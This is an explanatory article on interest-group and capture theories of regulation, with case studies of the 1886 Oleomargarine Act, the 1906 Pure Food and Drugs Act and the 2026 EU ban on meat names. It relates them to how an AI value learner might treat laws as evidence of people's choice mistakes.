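# Interest groups and the origins of consumer protection laws

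## Why it matters who wanted a consumer protection law

Consumer protection laws are statutes and rules whose stated purpose is to protect buyers or borrowers from harm, deception or their own errors. Examples include food labelling rules, occupational licensing (a legal ban on doing a job without a government credential) and usury laws, which cap the interest rate on loans. People often read such a law as a sign that legislators examined some kind of choice and found that buyers or borrowers commonly get it wrong. Many of these laws also have a rival explanation, in which established firms, professions, lenders or advocacy groups asked for the law and stood to gain from it.

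How much an outsider can learn from a law about the people it covers depends on which account of its origins is true. The outsider might be a judge, a historian or a value learner, which is an AI system that infers what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, statements and laws. A value learner has a particular reason to use laws as evidence, because behaviour alone does not show whether a person wanted an outcome or made a mistake.

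### Values and errors that fit the same choice

Suppose a woman borrows $400 for two weeks and pays a $60 fee. She may need the money so badly that $60 is a fair price to her. She may have misread the fee. Or she may wrongly expect to repay in two weeks and end up paying fees for months. The last two cases are choice mistakes, meaning choices that go against her own interests or values, but an observer who sees only the loan cannot tell the three cases apart.

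In economics, revealed preference is the method of inferring what people want from what they choose. Its counterpart in AI is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an agent act and infers the reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that the agent is pursuing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links the two fields and addresses a problem they share. Different reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour, so watching an agent may not reveal which one it is pursuing, even if it never errs.

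Error makes the difficulty much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure (biases included) that turns the reward into behaviour. The observed behaviour π is then p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them. The proof takes a line, since one can always define a planner that produces π no matter what reward it receives. An observer with perfect knowledge of everything the woman would do in every situation could still assign her any values at all. Three of the pairs that fit are these:

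- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- She wants the reverse of what she does and picks the worst option every time.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any one of them. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so a set of values and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The account of a person that other people would recognise, with particular biases of particular strengths in particular situations, probably needs a longer program, though they argued for this without proving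 it. In their framework, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it has at least half of the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best it could have done.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning what is good for them. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per step falls toward zero over time, the observer can identify the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. But the observer can't learn how much better that action is than the others, because for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. The observer's estimates of the rewards do improve under a different assumption, that the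 learner picks options with a probability that rises exponentially with their estimated value and that the learner's estimates converge on the truth. Similarly, one can treat repeat borrowing as evidence that the loan suits the borrower only if one already believes that borrowers learn from experience.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It recovered people's social values in fine detail from their choices in economic games, with measured uncertainty. It relied on a fixed model of how players choose, which is the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must bring. They call this a normative assumption, a belief about what people plausibly want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observing behaviour cannot supply it. People evidently share such assumptions, since they judge one another irrational all the time and often agree.

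Laws that restrict choices look like a written record of judgments about which choices are mistakes. A legislature that caps interest at 36 percent a year seems to have concluded that people who borrow at higher rates mostly act against their own interests. An AI system that learns what people value from their behaviour could treat the cap as evidence of whether a choice is mistaken or sound. The system needs evidence from outside the borrower's behaviour to tell mistakes from preferences.

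Legislators can cap interest rates for reasons unrelated to borrowers' mistakes. Banks may want to eliminate a competitor that lends at 100 percent, and a campaign group may object to such lending on principle, whatever borrowers think of it. If such laws would pass whether or not borrowers were making mistakes, they are poor evidence of mistakes, and a value learner that treated them as good evidence would learn the wishes of the most effective lobbyists. The learner should therefore give these laws less weight, which requires some idea of how often interest groups obtain them and by what means.

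### How a small group can win a law that costs more than it brings

An interest group is a set of people or firms with a shared stake who organise to influence law. Suppose a bill would keep new sellers out of a market and so raise the price a little. It would bring 1,000 established firms $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. It would cost 100 million buyers 20 cents each, or $20 million in total, which is twice what the firms would gain. If everyone knew the facts and voted, the bill would fail by 100 million to a few thousand.

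If a campaign for the bill costs $1 million and the firms split it evenly, each pays $1,000 for a return of $10,000. The buyers could in principle outbid them, since 11 cents from each would raise $11 million, more than the bill is worth to the firms. But collecting 11 cents from a stranger costs more than 11 cents, and a buyer who refuses to pay gets the same benefit as one who pays. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) developed this point into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action*, arguing that people in large groups usually do not find it individually worthwhile to bear the cost of pursuing a common interest. Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, a dictionary entry on the theory, calls the typical result the "exploitation of the great by the small".

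The 1,000 firms have a milder version of the buyers' problem, because each would get its $10,000 whether or not it contributed. Olson argued that smaller groups can overcome this with selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to members who contribute. A trade association might offer its members insurance or technical advice and pay for lobbying out of their dues. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler remarked that nobody had yet tested this part of the theory.

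In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs extended the argument to what voters know. In a passage that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces, he observes that one person's vote "is lost in a sea of other votes". A voter who studies the issues does all the work herself but changes nothing, and she would get whatever quality of government the other voters produce even if she didn't study. It is therefore sensible for each voter to stay uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance. In the example, a buyer who values her time at $20 an hour could spend 36 seconds on the bill before her time was worth more than the bill costs her, and she would need longer than that just to find out that the bill exists.

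Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, combined the two arguments in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. Consumers do not know what is at stake and could not easily organise if they did, while producers know exactly what to ask for and are few enough to organise. Elections do little to correct this, because a voter chooses a representative who takes positions on hundreds of bills. A legislator who voted against every favour to an industry would make a determined enemy each time and earn little gratitude from the public.

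### Public-interest theory and Stigler's attack on it

For much of the twentieth century, most economists explained regulation with public-interest theory, which holds that governments mostly adopt regulation to correct market failures, such as buyers' ignorance of quality. For example, patients cannot tell a skilled surgeon from an unskilled one, so good surgeons have trouble charging more for their skill and bad ones stay in business. A licensing law could fix that. Lancieri and colleagues trace the theory to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou and say it assumes that the regulator is a benevolent planner.

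In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) argued that the public interest theory of regulation rested on two assumptions: that markets work badly if left alone, and that regulation costs almost nothing. He objected that governments had not regulated where the theory would predict. About fifteen years of research had found no tendency for governments to regulate monopolies or industries that impose costs on outsiders. Industries had also requested much of the regulation themselves. Railroads supported the first Interstate Commerce Act because it banned them from charging different customers different prices, a practice that was undermining their cartels. The telephone company AT&T pressed for state regulation in order to end competition. Posner also objected that the theory did not explain how a public benefit turns into votes in a legislature.

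He did not consider the evidence decisive, because groups other than the regulated industry had also backed each of these laws. He also suggested two ways public-spirited laws might still come about. Voters may have moral scruples about using the ballot to exploit their neighbours, an idea he credited to the economist Ronald Coase. And politicians who face little competition may use some of their freedom to impose their own idea of the public good.

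Stigler (1971) changed the field with his attack in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This is the core of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article. Stigler treated the state's power to coerce as something that industries want and politicians can supply in exchange for votes and resources. He wrote that an industry may ask for cash, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry.

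Stigler's oil example shows how one can infer a law's purpose from its form. The United States then limited oil imports in the name of national defence, at a cost to Americans that Stigler put at $5 billion or more a year. The industry would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that it did not ask for cash because refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm that entered the business, whereas import quotas went to existing firms. If defence had been the goal, a tariff would have served it more cheaply, since the treasury would have kept the profits from keeping foreign oil out. The quotas fitted the interests of incumbents, meaning firms or workers already established in a market, better than the stated aim. They gave the refiners a rent, which is an income above what competition would allow, in this case through a legal restriction.

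Stigler also tested his thesis statistically. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He expected stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, because railroads there had more to lose, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where good roads could bear the load. For four-wheel trucks in the 48 states, all three factors were related to the limits as he predicted, and together they accounted for about half of the variation. Texas and Louisiana went further than most. They set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, and a 14,000-pound limit for trucks that served only one. The test supports a weaker claim than his thesis, though, because road damage, which is a public concern, helped predict the limits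 alongside the interests of railroads and farmers.

Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought they were few. Peltzman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later doubted this, Peltzman because industries had fought so many new regulations.

### From one winner to competition among groups

Posner asked why older versions of capture theory treated the regulated industry as the only group with influence. Customers also have a stake in regulation, and some are large shippers or farm organisations with their own lobbyists. A single agency may also regulate railroads, truckers and barge lines, and a theory in which "the industry" wins does not predict which of them the agency will favour.

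Peltzman reworked Stigler's theory in 1976 to deal with this. His politician favours a group only until a little more favour would lose as much support among the people who pay for it as it gains from the group. The favoured industry therefore never gets all it wants, and a regulated price will tend to settle somewhere between the competitive price and the monopoly price. In the example, the firms might prefer a bill that took $5 from each buyer, but the politician stops well short of that because some buyers would notice and some newspapers would write about it.

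Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) focused on the groups themselves. Each produces pressure, some more efficiently than others, and the outcome depends on the pressure from all sides. It also depends heavily on deadweight cost, which is what remains after subtracting the winners' gains from the losers' losses. In the example it is $10 million. According to Becker, a higher deadweight cost discourages the groups that collect a subsidy and encourages those who pay for it, because the payers then lose more for every dollar that reaches the winners. Wasteful laws should therefore meet more resistance than efficient ones. A law that corrects a real market failure does best, since its gains exceed its losses and its supporters can put more into pressure than its opponents. Becker could thus use one model to explain both why governments correct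 market failures and why they favour the powerful.

This is somewhat reassuring about consumer protection laws, but only if the losers can exert pressure. Where 100 million people lose 20 cents each, Olson's and Downs's arguments apply fully, and the losers do little to restrain the law.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) draws on Bruce Yandle's experience in government. Yandle, an economist, joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed federal rules. He expected to teach regulators some supply and demand, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules and were occasionally afraid that he would succeed in removing them.

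Yandle's explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists openly campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because legal competitors must shut for the day. Both groups gain, and regulators are content with a rule that is easy to administer. A bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition is any such alliance, open or tacit, between a group that wants a rule on principle and a group that profits from it. Yandle thought that private interests do best where there is a serious public concern whose "solution" happens to move money to them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* recounts how economists and legal scholars later applied the idea to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

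A coalition of Baptists and bootleggers makes a law harder to learn from than plain capture does. The Baptists are sincere, and they may be right that many drinkers harm themselves. Their speeches will fill the public record, while the bootleggers have good reason to stay quiet. Evidence that a profiteer backed the law therefore does not show that its stated purpose was a pretence. Even an honest moral campaign might have failed without the profiteer's help. The Baptists' sincerity also does not establish that Sunday drinking is a mistake by the drinkers' own standards, since some Baptists would want the bars shut even if it were not.

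### The politician's weights

Economists have put these forces into a single formula. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection for Sale*, who wrote about trade policy, assumed that politicians care about two things, the contributions they collect and the general welfare of voters. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, adapted the model to licensing. Their politician chooses the set of policies p that maximises

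Σ b(p) + ψ W(p)

Here b(p) is what an organised group will give if the politician enacts p, and the sum runs over all organised groups. W(p) is social welfare, and ψ ≥ 0 is the weight the politician puts on it. The weight may reflect conviction, or fear that costly policies will lose votes. A contribution can be a general understanding that an association supports legislators who support it; Carollo and colleagues do not have bribery in mind.

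Before the politician decides, each group announces what it will contribute for each possible policy. In equilibrium, a group offers one more dollar for a change that is worth one more dollar to its members. The politician therefore counts a dollar of benefit to a member of an organised group twice, once through the contribution, with a weight of 1, and once as part of social welfare, with a weight of ψ. A dollar of benefit to anyone else counts only as part of social welfare. So the politician acts as if maximising a total in which members of organised groups have a weight of 1 + ψ and everyone else has a weight of ψ.

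In the example, the bill scores (1 + ψ) × $10 million for the firms' gain minus ψ × $20 million for the buyers' loss, which equals $10 million × (1 − ψ). The bill therefore passes if ψ is below 1. More generally, a bill passes when the loss to unorganised people is less than 1 + 1/ψ times the gain to the organised group. As ψ goes to infinity, this multiple falls to 1, the extra weight of organised groups becomes negligible, and the politician behaves like a planner who cares only about total welfare. As ψ goes to zero, the multiple grows without limit, the welfare of unorganised people stops counting, and the politician sets policy only to collect the largest contributions.

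Estimates of ψ for trade policy are surprisingly high. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, an empirical study that shares its main title with the original model, found that American trade protection in 1983 fitted a government that weighted welfare 50 to 88 times as heavily as contributions. At a ψ of 50, a bill could pass only if it cost the public at most 2 percent more than it brought the lobby, and the example bill would fail badly. If the same held for consumer protection laws, a value learner would hardly need to discount them for lobbying.

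There are three reasons not to rely on this number. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get import quotas whenever imports surge. When they ran the standard test on their simulated data, the estimates matched the Grossman-Helpman model's predictions, so a good fit may be weak evidence of how politicians decide. The number also comes from one year of trade policy, which is very different from loan caps or barbers' licences. Finally, to the extent that ψ comes from fear of voters, it should be lower for laws whose costs voters never notice, so it would depend on the law as much as on the government.

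Carollo and colleagues draw two further conclusions, which they test against 150 years of licensing data. First, some regulation will serve consumers even when ψ is zero, because an association has reason to favour rules that customers value, which increase demand for the work and raise its members' pay. Second, whenever ψ is finite and meeting the standard costs association members less than it costs the average worker, the politician sets the standard higher than is best for society, even in occupations where some licensing does good. They expect members' costs to be lower in most cases, partly because of grandfathering, which exempts existing practitioners from some or all of a new requirement.

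### Three questions about any such law

These theories are mainly about who sought a law. Whether the law helps consumers is a separate question, and so is whether the choice it restricts is a mistake.

The motives of a law's sponsors are a poor guide to its effects. Electricians who lobby for licensing may want fewer rivals, but the licensing may still prevent house fires. Researchers could test its effects by comparing the number of fires and the prices electricians charge before and after the law. They would learn little about those effects from the electricians' letters to the legislature. Similarly, a charity that campaigns for a loan cap out of concern for the poor may leave some of them with no lender except an illegal one.

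A law can help people without correcting a mistake they made, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a town's only lender charges 60 percent interest. A farmer borrows at that rate to buy seed, and the crop earns more than the loan costs, so the farmer has made no mistake. A cap at 30 percent, if the lender can still make a living under it, leaves the farmer better off by limiting the lender's monopoly power. A value learner that treated the cap as evidence that the farmer's borrowing was a mistake would get the farmer's values wrong, even though the law did what its supporters promised. The opposite can also happen. A borrower may badly misjudge how long repayment will take, so that the loan is a real mistake, but the cap only drives that borrower to something worse.

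A value learner needs to know whether borrowers are making mistakes. The relevant evidence is whether they predict their own repayments correctly, whether they understand the fee, whether they choose differently once someone explains it, and whether they regret the loan afterwards. Knowing who sought the law only helps estimate how likely it was to pass if borrowers were making no mistake. A law with no lobby behind it can still rest on a legislator's wrong guess about what borrowers understand.

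## Food laws sought by rival producers: margarine, pure food and meat names

Legislators usually defend food laws as protection against buyers' mistakes about what they are buying, such as paying for butter and taking home margarine. Outsiders can check for this mistake more easily than for most others, because they can ask shoppers what they thought was in the packet and then test the contents. They can therefore compare the mistakes that a law's sponsors alleged with the mistakes that buyers actually made.

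Producers who faced a cheaper or newer rival helped bring about the American margarine law of 1886, the American food and drug law of 1906 and the European Union's 2026 rules on meat names. Sellers were deceiving many buyers before each of the American laws passed, but there is much less evidence of deception before the EU rules.

### Margarine and the Oleomargarine Act of 1886

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented oleomargarine, now called margarine, in 1869, and it reached the American market in the early 1870s. It cost much less than butter, so working-class households quickly adopted it. According to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*, American exporters were shipping 39 million pounds of it by 1884, almost twice as much as butter. In 1880 the proportions had been roughly the reverse.

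Dairy farmers organised against margarine, and from 1882 they had a National Association for the Prevention of Adulteration of Butter. By the mid-1880s, 17 states regulated margarine's packaging and labelling, and seven prohibited it. In 1886 Iowans sent their congressman postcards asking for margarine to be labelled. The US National Archives hold these as *Postcard Petitions to Label Oleomargarine*. A 25-cent pamphlet from the same year, T. L. McAlpine's *Oleomargarine and Butterine*, presented margarine as "the most gigantic swindle of modern times". It has chapters on how sellers evaded the law, the damage to dairy interests and the falling price of butter.

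The economist Ruth Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, used the interest-group theory of government to investigate why the United States and Canada regulated margarine so severely. According to a summary of the study by AIER, a free-market think tank, margarine makers often did mislabel their product, but proper labels would not have satisfied the dairy producers, who made up stories that margarine was unfit to eat and lobbied for special taxes, colour bans and outright prohibition. Canada banned margarine in 1886 and did not lift the ban for good until 1949.

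The US Congress passed the Oleomargarine Act in August 1886. Part of it addressed the alleged fraud by requiring makers to mark and stamp their product. The rest made margarine more expensive, through a tax of 2 cents a pound and annual fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers, according to *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2006), the economists Marc Law and Gary Libecap's study of a later food law. A grocer who sold ten pounds a week would have paid the $48 fee on 520 pounds a year, or about 9 cents a pound on top of the tax, which gave small shops a good reason not to stock margarine.

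Honest sellers paid these charges as well as dishonest ones, so the charges are hard to explain as a measure against fraud. Britain responded to the same complaint a year later, mainly by regulating the product's name. The *Margarine Act 1887*, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, required butter substitutes to be sold as margarine. The American Act also left butter makers free to dye butter. According to the magazine Reason's *The milk man cometh, and the Constitution goeth*, dairymen had long coloured pale winter butter to resemble the best June butter, and they routinely reworked rancid butter for sale. If Congress had been concerned only with whether buyers were misled, it would have had some reason to act against both practices, but it did not define reworked, or "renovated", butter as a separate product until 1902.

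The best evidence of how often margarine was sold as butter comes from the winter of 1900–1901, when dairy groups were asking for a much stricter law. The Senate Committee on Agriculture and Forestry, in *The Oleomargarine Bill* (1901), reported that the 1886 Act had worked for wholesalers but did little for the final buyer. A retailer could move margarine from its marked package to a plain wrapper and sell it as butter, and a hotel or boarding house could simply serve it. The committee concluded that a "very large proportion" of margarine reached consumers as butter.

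The committee recommended the dairy groups' bill, which is a reason to be wary of its conclusion about fraud. But the members of the House agriculture committee who opposed the bill also accepted that there was fraud. They said the only just complaint against the existing law was that retailers could easily switch wrappers. Since they were defending margarine, their admission is stronger evidence than the dairy side's accusations.

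In the same debate, the House committee's majority wrote that dealers sold four-fifths of all yellow margarine illegally. By then 32 states banned yellow margarine, so a sale there was illegal even if the shopper asked for margarine by name and was happy with it. Those states held four-fifths of the population. If the majority's figure is right, people there bought about as much yellow margarine per head as people elsewhere, and the state bans had little effect.

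The Grout bill, which the dairy groups wanted, raised the tax on yellow margarine from 2 to 10 cents a pound and cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent. These rates fit the aim of preventing fraud better than the flat tax of 1886 did, because diners can tell white margarine from butter even without seeing a label. But some of the bill's supporters openly wanted more than fraud prevention. Wisconsin's pure food commissioner told the House committee that they wanted to "drive the oleomargarine manufacturers out of the business". The president of the National Dairy Union called the 10-cent tax "repressive taxation".

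The opponents in the House offered a substitute that kept the existing licence fees, increased the penalties for fraud, and required makers to sell margarine only in one-pound and two-pound packages with the word "oleomargarine" pressed into each block. This would have made fraud by retailers much harder without raising the price of margarine. It would have done little about fraud in restaurants, though, so someone who cared only about fraud could still have preferred the tax. Congress enacted the 10-cent tax in 1902.

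Labour organisations had objected that some workers preferred, as a matter of pride, to eat yellow margarine. The senators replied that sellers were deceiving far more people than had this preference. They may have been right about the numbers, but the workers' objection shows that the colour rules also affected people who knew what they were eating. American Heritage's *Time Machine* describes how manufacturers in states with colour bans later sold white margarine with a small pellet of yellow dye, which buyers kneaded in at home, knowing that it was not butter.

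Congress repealed the federal tax on yellow margarine in March 1950. By 1955 all but two of the 15 states that had prohibited yellow margarine had lifted their restrictions, and in 1957 Americans for the first time ate more margarine per head than butter. Minnesota kept its ban until 1963 and Wisconsin until 1967, by which time smugglers were bringing in yellow margarine wholesale from neighbouring states. The dairy industry had meanwhile won other federal protection, including a ban on interstate trade in "filled" milk, in which vegetable oil replaces the milk fat. The Supreme Court upheld that ban in a case that Geoffrey Miller recounts in *The True Story of Carolene Products*.

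Dairy producers still defend the 1886 Act. In a piece on the farm news site AGDAILY, the National Milk Producers Federation argued that the industry's fight against deceptive labelling has benefited consumers ever since. The claim is fair for the stamps and labels, which helped people who wanted butter to get it, but it does not cover the tax and fees, which raised the price for people who wanted margarine. A value learner could reasonably treat the labelling rules as evidence that many buyers did not know what they were getting. If it treated the tax as evidence that eating margarine was a mistake, it would misjudge the millions who bought margarine knowingly.

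### The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906

Two industries fought over the margarine law. Twenty years later, Congress passed a much broader law against adulterated or misbranded food and medicine in interstate trade, and there were producers on every side of that debate.

Law and Libecap cite a 1902 Senate report that surveyed two decades of chemists' studies and found food adulteration reasonably common. Studies had found watered milk, butter stretched with margarine, cottonseed oil in lard sold as pure, and canned goods containing glucose and preservatives not listed on the label. Most buyers could not detect any of this at home. The evidence that such food made people ill was much weaker. Physicians disagreed about preservatives such as borax, and there was little sign of the widespread poisonings that some campaigners described.

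Many states already had pure food laws. About half of these laws assigned enforcement to no agency at all, and sellers in other states could avoid them by shipping goods in an unbroken original package. So there was a respectable case for a federal law. There were also many businesses that hoped to use one against a competitor:

- Distillers of straight whiskey in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania were losing customers to cheaper blended whiskey from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. They wanted blenders to disclose what was in the bottle. The blenders replied that this would give away their trade secrets.
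- Makers of baking powder from cream of tartar wanted wording that would handicap cheaper powder made with alum. By 1900 no bill could be worded without one camp or the other opposing it.
- Corn and hog farmers backed a bill, first introduced in 1890, in order to stop rivals from mixing cottonseed oil into lard. Cottonseed producers and their representatives killed it in the House after the Senate had passed it.
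- Physicians wanted to restrict patent medicines, the branded remedies that anyone could buy without seeing a doctor. These were often dangerous, and they also took business from physicians.

Law and Libecap draw on Donna Wood's 1986 book *The Strategic Uses of Public Policy* to explain why firms wanted regulation. In this account, businesses supported food laws to raise their rivals' costs, and the arrival of cheaper substitutes created much of the demand for these laws. Some support had a less predatory motive. Firms that sold nationally wanted one federal standard instead of many state ones, and a large Chicago wholesaler complained to senators that a merchant needed a lawyer for each state. A single standard saves national firms money without necessarily harming anyone, although it may replace a stricter state law.

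Government officials also had a stake in food laws. Harvey Wiley ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which would enforce a federal law and grow as a result. He fed preservatives to volunteers from the department's staff, who became known as the "poison squad", and spoke regularly at women's clubs about adulterated food. He also detested blended whiskey and, according to the historian James Harvey Young, plotted with the straight-whiskey distillers against the blenders.

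These interests blocked one another for more than a decade. The deadlock broke after the publication of a magazine series and a novel. In the autumn of 1905 Samuel Hopkins Adams wrote a series in *Collier's* about the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and Wiley's bureau helped with the chemistry. In 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, about the Chicago meatpacking plants. In the novel, packers rub soda into sour meat to remove the smell. Sinclair had mainly wanted to show how the plants treated their workers, but readers were angrier about the meat.

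Law and Libecap tested three explanations for the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906: public-interest theory, capture theory, and the possibility that officials and journalists worked up public alarm for their own benefit. They compared two Senate votes. On 3 March 1903, 32 percent of senators voted to take up a very similar bill, and on 21 February 1906, 71 percent voted for the Act itself.

For each vote, they used the interests in a senator's state to estimate the probability that the senator would vote yes. They measured producers by, for example, the value of patent medicines made per resident and whether the state made straight or blended whiskey. They measured reformers mainly by the dues residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol and wanted to regulate patent medicines because so many contained it. They also allowed for each senator's party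 and general ideology. If journalism broke the deadlock, hostile producers should have had less influence on the second vote than on the first, and reformers more.

| Interest in the senator's state | Effect on the chance of a yes vote, 1903 | Effect, 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes straight whiskey | up 42 points | up 39 points |
| Makes blended whiskey | down 13 points | no clear effect |
| One more dollar of patent medicines made per resident | down 14 points | no clear effect |
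| Temperance dues higher by one standard deviation | no clear effect | up about 15 points |

The results fit the prediction, and Law and Libecap concluded that each of the three explanations is partly right. Straight-whiskey distillers and their rivals behaved as capture theory predicts. Reformers also had influence, but only after newspapers and magazines took up the cause.

The test is weaker than it looks in the table. There were only three blended-whiskey states and four straight-whiskey states, so each whiskey result depends on six or eight senators. The two votes also differ in kind, since the earlier one was about whether to consider a bill. The Senate passed the Act in 1906 by 63 votes to 4, so a yes share of 71 percent implies that Law and Libecap counted absent senators together with opponents. The results for that year may therefore partly reflect who turned up. An effect can also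 be clear in one year and unclear in another without having changed. By a rough calculation from their published estimates, treating the votes as independent, the temperance effect would appear to grow as much as they found by chance about one time in eight.

Law and Libecap's use of temperance dues to represent consumer interests is also open to question, because many members of the union would have wanted alcohol out of medicine even if every buyer had known it was there. They were close to Baptists in Yandle's sense, and the coalition for the Act even joined them with distillers, who wanted the bill for its whiskey clauses.

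The producers who had lobbied for the Act gained little from it in the end. Wiley at first tried to enforce it in ways that favoured straight whiskey and food without preservatives, but the officials who succeeded him at the bureau had no close ties to those industries. They had a small staff and found it hard to win in court, so they mostly offered firms technical advice and certified the quality of their products. Many foods improved, and there were few new barriers to entry. Patent medicines had alarmed the public most, but a 1912 amendment required the bureau to prove intent to defraud, and the bureau never managed to control the trade's misleading claims.

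The companion law on meat, the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, can also be read in two ways. Newman (2024), an economist, notes that many historians treat it as a standard example of a law in the public interest, while the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the large Chicago packers sold safe food and lobbied vigorously for the law. Small butchers had supported an 1891 inspection law in the hope of holding back the packers, who also supported it because they needed inspection certificates to sell meat abroad.

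The 1906 Act deserves more weight as evidence than the support of distillers, physicians and an ambitious official would suggest. The distillers had wanted such a law for years without getting it. Just before it passed, the public learned what was in patent medicines, and that information was largely accurate. The Act is therefore decent evidence that buyers did not know what they were consuming. It is weaker evidence that ordinary processed food was dangerous, because frightening stories would have led Congress to act whether or not they were true.

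### The EU ban on meat names for plant-based food

Margarine makers often hid what they were selling, but the makers of soy steaks and vegetarian bacon usually advertise that their products contain no meat, since that is why many customers buy them. Livestock farmers nevertheless argue that names like "soy steak" mislead consumers and harm the livestock sector. EU consumption of plant-based alternatives to meat has grown fivefold since 2011, according to the European consumer organisation BEUC.

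The ban is part of a law about farmers' incomes. The European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen farmers' position with the firms that buy from them. According to a UK government memorandum held by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the European Parliament then went beyond the scope of that proposal by adding protection for meat names. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a compromise on 5 March 2026. Negotiators dropped a broader ban that would have covered "burger", "sausage" and "nugget", but added "steak" and "liver" in the last round. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

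The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) of 8 July defines meat as the edible parts of an animal and reserves the word "meat" and 31 other terms for products made from it. The terms are beef, veal, pork, poultry, chicken, turkey, duck, goose, lamb, mutton, ovine, goat, drumstick, tenderloin, sirloin, flank, loin, ribs, shoulder, shank, chop, wing, breast, thigh, brisket, ribeye, T-bone, rump, bacon, steak and liver. Fish products are exempt, and the Commission may also exempt names whose meaning is clear from long use. The naming rules came into force on 18 August 2026, but companies have until August 2029 to comply, according to Protein Production Technology's *EU meat naming rules become law* (2026). They may sell older stock for up to three years after that.

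The ban applies even when the label discloses what the food is made from. A company may not call a product "vegan bacon", however large the word "vegan" is on the packet. The reserved terms are also banned for food grown from animal cells in a factory, so a product grown from chicken cells can't be called "cultivated chicken". A rule meant only to prevent confusion could have required a prominent "plant-based" or "cultivated" next to the familiar name, much as Britain's 1887 Act required the word "margarine".

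In TheJournal.ie's *EU to ban labelling plant-based products as 'steaks' or 'bacon'* (2026), the sponsor, Céline Imart, a cereal farmer and right-wing member of Parliament from France, called the June vote "a victory for our producers" and for "the clarity owed to consumers". The preamble to the law gives the same two reasons. It describes livestock farming as vulnerable to shocks and global competition, and subject to high standards that the market does not always reward. It also states that consumers need clear names to make well-informed choices, especially if they want the nutrients they associate with meat. The passage gives no estimate of how many shoppers the existing names mislead.

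Consumer organisations opposed the ban, as did environmental groups and food retailers in Germany, the largest European market for these products. In *EU confusingly bans some “meaty” names for plant-based foods* (2026), BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, called the claim that the names confuse consumers "nonsense" and cited BEUC's finding that around 70 percent of consumers agree with the names. No opponents of the ban conceded that sellers were cheating, whereas in the margarine debate even opponents of the stricter bill had conceded this about retailers.

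BEUC's figure is useful but inconclusive, because it measures what people think companies should be allowed to call a product, not whether the name confuses shoppers. People can approve of a name that confuses others, or understand "vegan steak" but object to it because they want to support farmers. BEUC is also an advocacy group and was campaigning against the ban when it cited the figure. A direct test would give shoppers the same packet under different names and ask whether it contains meat, how much protein they expect and how they would cook it. The cooking question matters because a ban can also create confusion. Shoppers may have a better idea of what to do with a "soy steak" than with a "soy slice".

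A protected name lets a producer who meets a costly standard charge for it, and lets buyers rely on the name without reading the small print. This is a better argument for livestock producers than the claim that people mistake tofu for beef. The producers' federation Euro Foie Gras (2026) made it when the EU confirmed that raw duck foie gras must weigh at least 300 grams, and raw goose foie gras at least 400, to carry the name. For steak, the argument would be that farmers spent generations building the word's association with a certain taste and nutritional content, and that makers of substitutes now benefit from it. A shopper may know that a soy steak contains no meat and still overestimate its protein, a mistake that BEUC's 70 percent figure does not address.

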